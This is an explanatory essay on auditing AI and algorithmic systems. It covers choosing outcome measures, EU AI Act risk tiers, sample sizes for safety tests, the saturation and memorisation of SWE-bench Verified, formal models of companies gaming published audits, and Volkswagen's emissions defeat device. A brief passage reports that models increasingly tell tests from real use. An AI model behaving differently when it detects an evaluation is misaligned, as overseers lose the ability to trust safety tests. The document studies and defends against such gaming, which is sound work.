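*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The score uses insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care will cost in the following year. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualify automatically, and doctors consider those above the 55th.

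The researchers used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital to check whether the score was calibrated across race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome. The result depends on which outcome the auditor chooses.

| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
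| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score would have passed an audit based on cost, since costs differed by only 3% or 4%, but failed one based on illness, because Black patients had to be considerably sicker than White patients to get the same score. The results differ because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, lower trust and discrimination by doctors could all contribute to this gap.

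An impact ratio would have misled the auditor about which group was at a disadvantage. Black patients made up about 12% of the data and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so White patients qualified at about 0.63 times the Black rate. Under the four-fifths rule, that ratio would suggest a disadvantage for White patients. But the ratio doesn't account for need, and Black patients were much sicker on average.

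To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents this as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. A new model would probably raise the share by less, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used their actual illnesses. When the researchers trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted cost and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions.

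The usual industry metric would have favoured the cost model. The patients that model ranked as highest-risk accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the model that predicted illness. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. Repeating that check at more hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the model could pass wherever Black patients receive less care for the same illness.

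The programme aimed partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the developer's choice of cost reasonable. A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of who would benefit from extra care. Doctors' judgment didn't solve the problem. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should identify who chose the objective, name any stand-in measures, and explain why those measures represent the real goal. Statistical checks can help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests the AEquity method on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased of the three. An auditor still has to think of alternative measures and obtain data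 on them.

### Does fairness at one hospital predict fairness at another?

An auditor who has chosen the right outcome may still want to apply one hospital's fairness result to another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models checked for three conditions or for a healthy chest. The fairness gap was the difference between groups in how often a model wrongly cleared a sick patient.

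Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between a model's fairness gap between age groups in Boston and the same gap elsewhere was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked well for the other sites. For detecting collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had negative correlations and three had positive correlations below 0.5.

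The other eight were more encouraging, but even a high correlation only means that the models rank in roughly the same order, and every model's gap could still double at the new site. Accuracy can also fall at a new site. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports losses of up to 24% in specificity (the share of healthy people whom a model correctly clears) on outside data. The evidence on race is also weaker than the number of datasets suggests, because only the Boston and California data recorded it.

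Yang and colleagues found a more promising way to choose a model. They measured how easily a second model could predict a patient's age, sex or race from the first model's internal representation of the image. Models that contained less of this information were often the fairest at new sites. Choosing a model this way may improve a hospital's odds of getting a fair one, but it doesn't predict how large the gap will be at that hospital.

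### Repeated local validation

In 2023, Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing external validation, in which researchers test a model on data from elsewhere, with repeated validation at each hospital that uses it. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for this approach, in which each site tests the model before using it and keeps checking it for as long as it is in service. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool is ever fully validated, because patients and care keep changing, but still considers external validation essential for tools meant for use beyond the place where they were developed. A hospital can use external results to help decide whether a model is worth trying, and local results to help choose a cut-off.

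A hospital can start by running the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this as an intermediate step, and suggests matching the amount of validation to the planned use and its consequences instead of setting one minimum for every tool. Later checks are harder because the alerts can affect the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because these are part of the clinical definition of sepsis, ordering them can make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues saw no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely in their study.

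A figure for a whole hospital may also be too broad. Dutta and colleagues found that the model's AUROC for predictions over the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall result would mislead a hospital that wants to use the model only in intensive care, much as a pooled hiring audit would mislead a job applicant.

Small hospitals may not have enough cases for these checks. Dutta and colleagues' data included two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together, the two had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the clinical definition, and 19 under the definition based on Medicare's reporting. If a model catches 60% of 102 cases, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points takes about 370 cases, which one such hospital would need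 more than three years to collect. By then the model or the patients may have changed, and checking each age or racial group separately would take far longer.

Fitting a model locally can require even more data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits, which would take one of its critical access hospitals about 20 years to accumulate. Instead, the whole network shared one model. Its AUROC was 0.89 at the critical access hospitals and 0.88 at the academic centres, so sharing seems to have worked reasonably well by that measure. A small hospital outside a network could look for similar hospitals to share data with, but it would still need some cases of its own to check that those hospitals are similar.

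## Moving a metric from one risk tier to another

A sepsis model that moves to another hospital can still do the same kind of harm, by missing an illness, but a metric can also be reused where the stakes are very different. Laws and company policies sort AI systems into risk tiers and set stricter duties for the higher ones. They often don't specify which metric and pass mark an auditor should use in each tier, even though evidence that is good enough for a low tier may be far too weak for a high one.

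### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It allows high-risk systems if they meet requirements such as those for testing and accuracy. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent, and the act doesn't regulate systems with little or no risk.

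A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as surgical robots, or if its use is on a list that includes scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating people for credit. The tier therefore depends on the use. If a company builds a CV sorter and a tool for writing product descriptions on the same language model, only the CV sorter will be high-risk.

Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify a metric or a pass mark. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose and that the provider has defined in advance. Recital 74, an explanatory passage, adds that accuracy should reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art.

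These provisions fit the view that a metric is valid only for a particular use. But they leave most of the choice of metric to the provider, who benefits from an easy test. One company could declare its CV sorter's overall accuracy and another its AUROC, and an employer would have no good way to compare the two products.

Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could narrow that choice. If a system conforms to one published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality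 management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rest are still in development, so providers have no harmonised standard for how to measure a CV sorter's accuracy or how accurate it should be. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman calls for more openness about the process.

Papers from spring 2026 give 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, has since postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the standards were late. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

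Systems on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that launches a CV sorter in early 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new private employers, with quite different applicants, without meeting the act's accuracy rules. Such a change of setting can damage a metric's validity as much as a change in design can.

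### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to their capabilities. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models and instead pointed companies to a code of practice. Companies that follow the code don't get the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

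The code deals with the validity of tests more directly than Article 15 does. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, expect companies to use state-of-the-art methods unless simpler ones can rule out a risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's requirements on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. Testers have to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the company expects people to use it. They might give the model more computing time, better tools or a different scaffold.

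METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, outlined a company safety framework based on the code. The framework calls for external validity, reproducibility, safety margins and internal validity. A result is internally valid if nothing in the test's set-up, such as a scoring error, explains it. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices, from test design to documentation, that may help testers meet such standards.

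### How much testing a higher tier needs

A safety margin or a probabilistic threshold is only useful if the test is large enough to check it. Suppose a tool gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

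(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

A clean run of 1,000 trials therefore supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. That may be fine for a tool that recommends films. But if people use a medical tool a million times a year, a 0.3% failure rate means 3,000 dangerous answers a year. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 clean trials. The 1,000-trial test would be almost useless for this, because a tool that fails once in 1,000 uses, a hundred times the limit, still has a 37% chance of completing it without a failure.

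The larger test also rejects many good tools. A tool that fails once in a million uses has a failure rate one-tenth of the limit, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. An auditor can allow one failure, but the test then needs about 474,000 trials to support the same limit.

All these figures assume independent trials. If an auditor writes 50 questions and rephrases each one 20 times, and the tool treats every version of a question alike, the 1,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones. If none of them fails, the results support an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate.

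The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real queries are of a kind that the test omits, such as questions in another language, and the tool fails on 10% of them. Its failure rate in use is then at least 1 in 1,000, but it could still pass 300,000 trials without a failure. More trials of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in a wrong failure rate. The formula doesn't help much against deliberate misuse either, because an attacker can search for the rare request that works and then repeat it.

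### Tests that can no longer rule out a higher tier

AI companies also have their own risk tiers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Typically, a company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and applies stronger safeguards if the model reaches a threshold.

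Many of these tests can only rule out a higher risk tier. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task probably can't do the real one, but a model that passes may not be able to do it either. Once models score near the maximum on the easy test, it no longer rules anything out, and the company needs a harder test or some other kind of evidence.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also find that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

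Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that many of the most capable models now score highly on routine cybersecurity tests. Cisco built a new internal test for its security models because existing tests could not measure the models' abilities well. Amin Karbasi, its chief AI scientist, thinks that if every model scores 95%, it could mean companies are training on the tests.

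Harder tests can be expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a version of a popular cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At that price, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. Even if a model exploited none of them, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as above. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

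Companies also compare a new model with earlier ones or with their own staff. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the developer's tests of the model, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It judged that the model was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in research ability and not close to substituting for the company's scientists and engineers. Assessing whether a model could substitute for a researcher gets much closer to the ability that matters than scoring it on short problems. But outsiders can't easily repeat such a judgement, and the developer has an interest in the answer.

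A comparison also carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. In the same card, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5, the danger from the model's own behaviour, as very low. It did so partly because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

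The EU's code of practice permits a similar argument. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it, companies must have independent evaluators assess a model unless they have already shown it to be comparably safe to another model, or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception is only as reliable as the evidence that the other model is safe.

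### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has published its reasons for adopting and then abandoning one risk metric, the share of problems a model solves on the benchmark SWE-bench. Each problem is a real one from one of 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, then writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else.

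OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that flaws in the original benchmark made models look less capable than they were. In a risk assessment, underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the model can end up in too low a tier.

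To fix this, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the problems. Three developers checked each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious flaw, such as a vague description or a test that rejected correct solutions. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI and the original researchers released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original problems and 33.2% of the new set. If the cutoff between two risk tiers were 25%, the model's tier would depend on the version of the test.

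OpenAI acknowledged other limits from the start. The problems were public, so models had probably seen some of them in training, and they covered only a small part of the Medium level. Scores also depended heavily on the scaffold. On a shorter version of the benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems with one scaffold and 28.3% with another.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the score. Over the previous six months, the best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. One hidden test, for instance, required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

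The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI picked, which a strong model had found difficult, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If those 82 are impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can't score much above 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

Some models had information about the problems that the test did not give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it recalled information from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

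Flawed tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it. How people use the score determines which fault does more harm. A customer choosing a coding tool should worry more about memorised answers, because they make a weak model look strong. In a risk assessment, memorised answers might lead only to unnecessary safeguards, while flawed tests could hide a dangerous ability. An auditor can't simply correct the score, because nobody knows how much each fault contributes to a model's result.

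OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro until better benchmarks are available. It found some memorised material there too, but much less, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The company also called for more tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, which cost more to produce and run. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

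### The case for a common metric

If each tier or system had its own tests, developers who chose those tests could choose easy ones. GPT-4's scores of 2.7% and 28.3% with different scaffolds suggest how much this could matter, since a company that wanted to keep a model in a lower tier could report the result from the weaker scaffold. A common metric with a fixed method removes that option. It also lets regulators compare systems in different tiers and notice when a low-tier product starts to perform like a high-tier one. The Digital Omnibus makes a related argument that standards and guidance reduce the risk of member states applying the law unevenly.

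An auditor can keep most of these benefits by using the same metric in every tier while changing the pass mark and the number of trials. For example, the auditor could measure the rate of dangerous answers for both a film recommender and a medical adviser, using 1,000 trials for the first and 300,000 for the second. The medical trials would have to come from realistic medical queries, so the two rates would not be strictly comparable. The auditor could compare the systems fairly by running a small shared set of questions on both, and use the 300,000 medical trials to decide whether the medical adviser passes.

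The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, recommends another compromise for general-purpose models, in which only those flagged by a cheap test undergo more rigorous and expensive safety tests. This saves money, but a dangerous model can be missed at either stage. If the cheap test flags 90% of dangerous models and the expensive tests catch 95% of those, the two stages together catch only 85.5%. If models have saturated the cheap test, nearly all of them will go on to the expensive tests, which is safe but saves almost nothing. If the cheap test underestimates models, as the original SWE-bench did, some dangerous ones will never reach the expensive tests.

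## Formal models: what an audit can guarantee once its rules are public

Companies often know how an auditor will test them. An employer in New York can read the formula for the impact ratio, and an AI developer can download many safety benchmarks. Researchers model this as a game in which the auditor first publishes a metric and a pass mark, and the company then chooses the response that serves it best while still passing. A guarantee in such a model holds for every response the company could choose, so the auditor doesn't have to guess its motives.

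### The published-audit game

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study an auditor who checks how much harmful content an online platform recommends to children. A detector gives every item a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for content that looks more harmful. The audit score is the average detector score, weighted by exposure:

*M* = Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>i</sub>,

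where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share of recommendations that go to item *i* and *m*<sub>i</sub> is its detector score. The platform passes if *M* is no higher than the pass mark, which is 0.20 in the main example.

The same content can appear in several versions, with different captions, thumbnails or wording, and the detector may score them very differently. The auditor therefore publishes classes of versions that mean the same thing. One class in the paper contains four sentences that express hatred of women in slightly different words. A metric has manipulation invariance if its value stays the same whenever the platform swaps one version for another from the same class. The weighted average lacks this property if any two versions in a class have different detector scores.

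The main example has four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item has an original version, which scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and a disguised version, which scores between 0.10 and 0.15. The platform profits most from a disguised harmful item. If it recommends only that item, its audit score is 0.15, so it passes even though every recommendation is harmful.

The auditor can still calculate a limit on harmful exposure. If *H* is the harmful share of recommendations and *α* is the lowest score of any harmful item, harmful items alone contribute at least *αH* to the audit score. Therefore

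*H* ≤ *M*/*α*.

With a pass mark of 0.20 and a lowest harmful score of 0.10, the upper limit on the share is 2.0, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

### The repair and its price

Burnat and Davidson's repair gives every version the highest detector score in its class, so swapping versions no longer changes the audit score. The lowest harmful score rises to 0.85, which lowers the limit to 0.20/0.85, or about 0.235. The table compares this repair with a milder one that uses the class average.

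| Score given to each version | Lowest harmful score | Limit on harmful share | Harmful share the platform chooses | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.820 |
| Class average | 0.475 | 0.421 | 0.146 | 0.683 |
| Class maximum | 0.85 | 0.235 | 0.074 | 0.672 |

The last two columns assume the platform maximises its profit, but the limit doesn't depend on that assumption. A platform trying to do as much harm as possible could reach a harmful share of about 0.19 under the class maximum. It couldn't reach 0.235, because the harmless items also have scores above zero and use up part of the allowance.

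A repair that treats all versions in a class alike and never lowers a detector score must give every version at least the highest score in the class. The class maximum gives them exactly that score, so it raises scores the least of any such repair. The class average is slightly better for the platform but allows twice as much harm in this example.

Burnat and Davidson also generated 500 random catalogues of content. When each version kept its own score, the most profitable strategy that passed the audit consisted entirely of harmful content in every catalogue. After the repair, an average of 11.6% of it was harmful. They gave every harmful class a low-scoring version that was slightly more profitable, so the test shows how large the problem can be but not how common it is on real platforms.

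The guarantee depends on the auditor classifying items correctly. If the auditor may have mislabelled some items, the limit on expected harmful exposure becomes *M*/*α* + *η*, where *η* is the largest chance of error for any single item. With an *α* of 0.90 and an *η* of 0.18, the limit is 0.402. The average error rate can't replace *η*. If one item in 1,000 is harmful but labelled harmless, the average error is only 0.1%, yet the platform could devote all its recommendations to that item. Checking every version doesn't take prohibitively long. If three people each judge 20 versions at one a minute, the work takes one person-hour in total.

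The detector must also recognise at least one version of each harmful class. If the highest score in some class is 0.05, the limit for the whole platform rises to 4, so Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such classes separately as uncertified. The guarantee covers only the kinds of change the auditor has listed. The model does not cover platforms that invent a new disguise or lobby for convenient classes.

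The repair can overestimate harm. Suppose two versions of a harmless news report about self-harm score 0.05 and 0.60. The repair gives both 0.60. If everything else on the platform scores 0.05, a platform that shows nothing harmful will fail the audit when the report makes up more than 27% of its recommendations. The main example doesn't show this problem because each of its harmless classes has only one version.

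Stricter rules about which versions belong together reduce such overestimates but can weaken the guarantee. In a smaller example, a stricter rule separated a disguised harmful item from its original. The lowest harmful score fell from 0.85 to 0.10, and the limit at a pass mark of 0.20 rose from 0.235 back to 2.0.

### Passing with one model and using another

The platform in that game honestly reports what it recommends, but a company in a fairness audit might show the auditor one model and use another on the public.

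Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company that replaces its model after the audit. The auditor can repeat the old questions at any time, so the new model must give the same answers about everyone the auditor tested. It can treat everyone else differently. If the company's models are flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the gap in selection rates between two groups could lie anywhere in a range of width

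2 − (*t*<sub>A</sub> + *t*<sub>B</sub>),

where *t* is the share of each group that the auditor tested. Without any tests the width is 2, because the gap can run from −1, where the model selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other, to 1, where it does the reverse.

Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model selects half of each. The auditor tests 100 men and 100 women and correctly finds no gap. The company can then switch to a model that gives the tested people the same results but selects every untested man and no untested woman. It now selects 95% of men and 5% of women, a gap of 0.90. The company could also favour women by 0.90, so the range of gaps consistent with the audit is 1.8 wide. Only the number of people tested affects this width, so no method of choosing them gives a narrower range than random sampling.

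An auditor who knows which group the company wants to favour can do a little better, but not much. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, prove that the gap can still grow by at least

(*N* − *B*)/*s*,

where *N* is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, *B* is the number the auditor tests, and *s* is the size of the larger group. In the example, the company could accept the 500 rejected men and reject the 500 selected women, so *N* is 1,000. Even if the auditor tested 200 of exactly these people, the gap could grow by 0.8. To keep the growth down to 0.05, the auditor would have to test 950 of them, nearly half of all 2,000 applicants.

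These results describe the worst case. A simple model is much easier to audit because each of its answers limits what the others can be. If a company selects everyone above some exam score, a few tests near the cut-off nearly determine the whole rule. Godinot and colleagues tested four families of models on data about students' exams, criminal defendants and incomes, with audits covering 10% of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, linear models and simple neural networks left very little room for manipulation. On the exam and income data, the most flexible tree-based models came close to the maximum range of 2.

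The most accurate models were mostly easy to audit, which helps if the company is honest. But a dishonest company could choose a hard-to-audit model and usually lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Verma and colleagues also found much less manipulation in practice than their worst case allows. With a simple logistic regression model and the data on defendants, little room for it remained once the auditor had tested about 50 people.

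Companies also have legitimate reasons to change their models, and a ban on changing any tested answer could block useful updates. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose that the company tell the auditor what kind of model it wants to use next. The auditor then looks for models of that kind with the same fairness value as the audited one. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model the company used before.

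### What the auditor's own knowledge is worth

A company can also lie during the audit by changing its answers to the auditor while users keep getting the old ones. It may need very few changes. If the auditor tests 200 people from each of two groups, changing two answers can reduce the gap between the groups by 0.01.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, give the auditor a set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor flags the company as dishonest if

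(answers that differ from the correct ones)/(all answers) > *τ*,

where *τ* is the highest error rate that the auditor would expect from an honest model. If the company knows the correct answers and *τ*, this check gives no protection, as long as some set of answers is both fair enough and accurate enough to pass. The company can simply submit that set.

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 cases, 500 from each group, the correct selection rates are 60% and 40%, and *τ* is 15%. A company that knows the correct answers can copy them and change 100 in one group. This removes the gap with an error rate of 10%, so the company passes both checks. A company that doesn't know the correct answers has to start from its own model. Suppose that model has the same gap and a 12% error rate, and the company changes 100 answers that are right as often as the rest. Then 88 changes add an error and 12 remove one.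 The error rate rises to 19.6%, which is above *τ*, so the auditor catches the company.

In the proof for secret data, the chance of detection depends on the ratio *δ*/*τ*, where *δ* is how far the correct answers are from the nearest perfectly fair set. In the example, *δ* is 10%. If the correct answers are already fair, *δ* is zero and the auditor cannot detect the lie this way. As *δ* approaches *τ*, detection becomes certain. The formula treats every model the auditor would find plausible as equally likely, which real models won't be.

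Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on US census records and photographs of celebrities. They doctored the answers using standard techniques for making models fairer, and found that a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When they increased the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide undetected fell to zero for recognising whether someone was smiling, but not in the other three tests, which included predicting employment. Even an honest company's model makes more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors, which gives a dishonest company more room to lie.

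### Comparing two sources

If the only data come from a channel that the company built for auditors, no number of queries can expose a careful lie. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, therefore compare that channel with a source outside the company's control, such as the results that ordinary users see. The two sources needn't match perfectly. If an honest company's answers seem to disagree in a share *e* of cases because of matching errors, and a dishonest company changes a share *γ* of its answers, the expected rate of disagreement is

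*γ*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *γ*)*e*.

With *e* at 5% and *γ* at 10%, this is 14%. In 100 comparisons, an honest company would produce about five disagreements and a dishonest one about 14. An auditor who flags any company with more than nine disagreements would wrongly accuse an honest company about 3% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 91% of the time.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such an audit with US income data. The company's real model had an impact ratio of 0.24 for women, and the company changed enough rejections of women to acceptances to appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The second source didn't record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time. More comparisons improved detection but left fewer queries for estimating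 the impact ratio.

The auditor must estimate *e* without the company's help. If the company persuaded the auditor that 14% of honest answers disagree, it could make the same lie look like ordinary noise, and the chance of detection would fall to about 5%. The company must also be unable to tell the auditor apart from ordinary users. A second source may not be independent even if someone else runs it. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), for example, considers a group of auditors in which one secretly works for the platform.

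### What secrecy adds

An auditor can publish the metric, the pass mark and a large pool of possible test cases, but hide which cases count. In the protocol from Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, the company commits to an answer for every case in the pool. The auditor then reads a sample of the answers with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries someone has looked up. The sample also includes a few check cases for which the auditor already knows the company's real answers. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers, the chance that at least one of *k* check cases exposes it is

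1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check case.

Godinot and colleagues give an example that uses data on criminal defendants and 50 check cases. A company that knows the test has to change 39 of 1,389 answers to hide half of its racial gap, and its chance of being detected is 68%. If the test is hidden and drawn from a pool of 2,778 cases, they assume the company changes 156 answers, which raises the chance to 90%. In most of their other examples, hiding the test roughly doubled the chance of detection.

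The real benefit of hiding the test is probably smaller, because the 156 changes would remove the whole gap from the pool, which is more than the company needs. By a normal approximation, about 94 changes give the company an 80% chance of passing, and the auditor would then detect the changes about 75% of the time. Hiding the test also helps little when one group is very small, because a few changes can shift that group's rate. In data on hateful posts where the smallest group made up 8% of the pool, the reported chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

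### Which guarantees survive publication?

| Guarantee | If the company knows the whole test | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on harmful recommendations, after the repair | Holds | Correct classes and honest exposure data |
| Fairness of a flexible model after a single audit | Fails | Repeated audits |
| Detecting lies from known correct answers | Fails | Secret answers, and a task with few honest errors |
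| Detecting lies by comparing two sources | Holds if the company can't recognise the auditor | Independent data and an independent estimate of matching errors |
| Detecting lies with a hidden sample | Weaker | Secrecy about which cases count, and check cases |

Repeated audits help only if the auditor tests new people each time. In the example with 2,000 applicants, asking about the same 200 people again would produce the same answers and miss the new gap of 0.90. A fresh random sample of 100 men and 100 women would measure that gap to within about 0.06. But if the company can tell when the auditor is asking, it can switch back to the old model during the audit, so the auditor also needs to see the results that ordinary users get. Verma and colleagues leave the mathematics of repeated audits to future work, so nobody can yet use their bound to work out how often an auditor should return.

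## Case reports: ratings gamed after the test became known

Case reports describe what some companies have done once they knew the test, while formal models cover what a company could do. Two of the best-documented cases come from car testing, where outsiders can take a car that passed and measure it again under different conditions.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

New car models in the United States have to pass a laboratory emissions test. An important metric for diesel cars is the amount of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, which must stay within the legal limit. The test procedure is public, so Volkswagen knew exactly how a car would run during it. The company's software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the official violation notice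 quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the emission controls fully on only when it detected a test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The cars met the limit in the laboratory, but in normal driving those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times. These are maximums, so the typical excess may have been much smaller.

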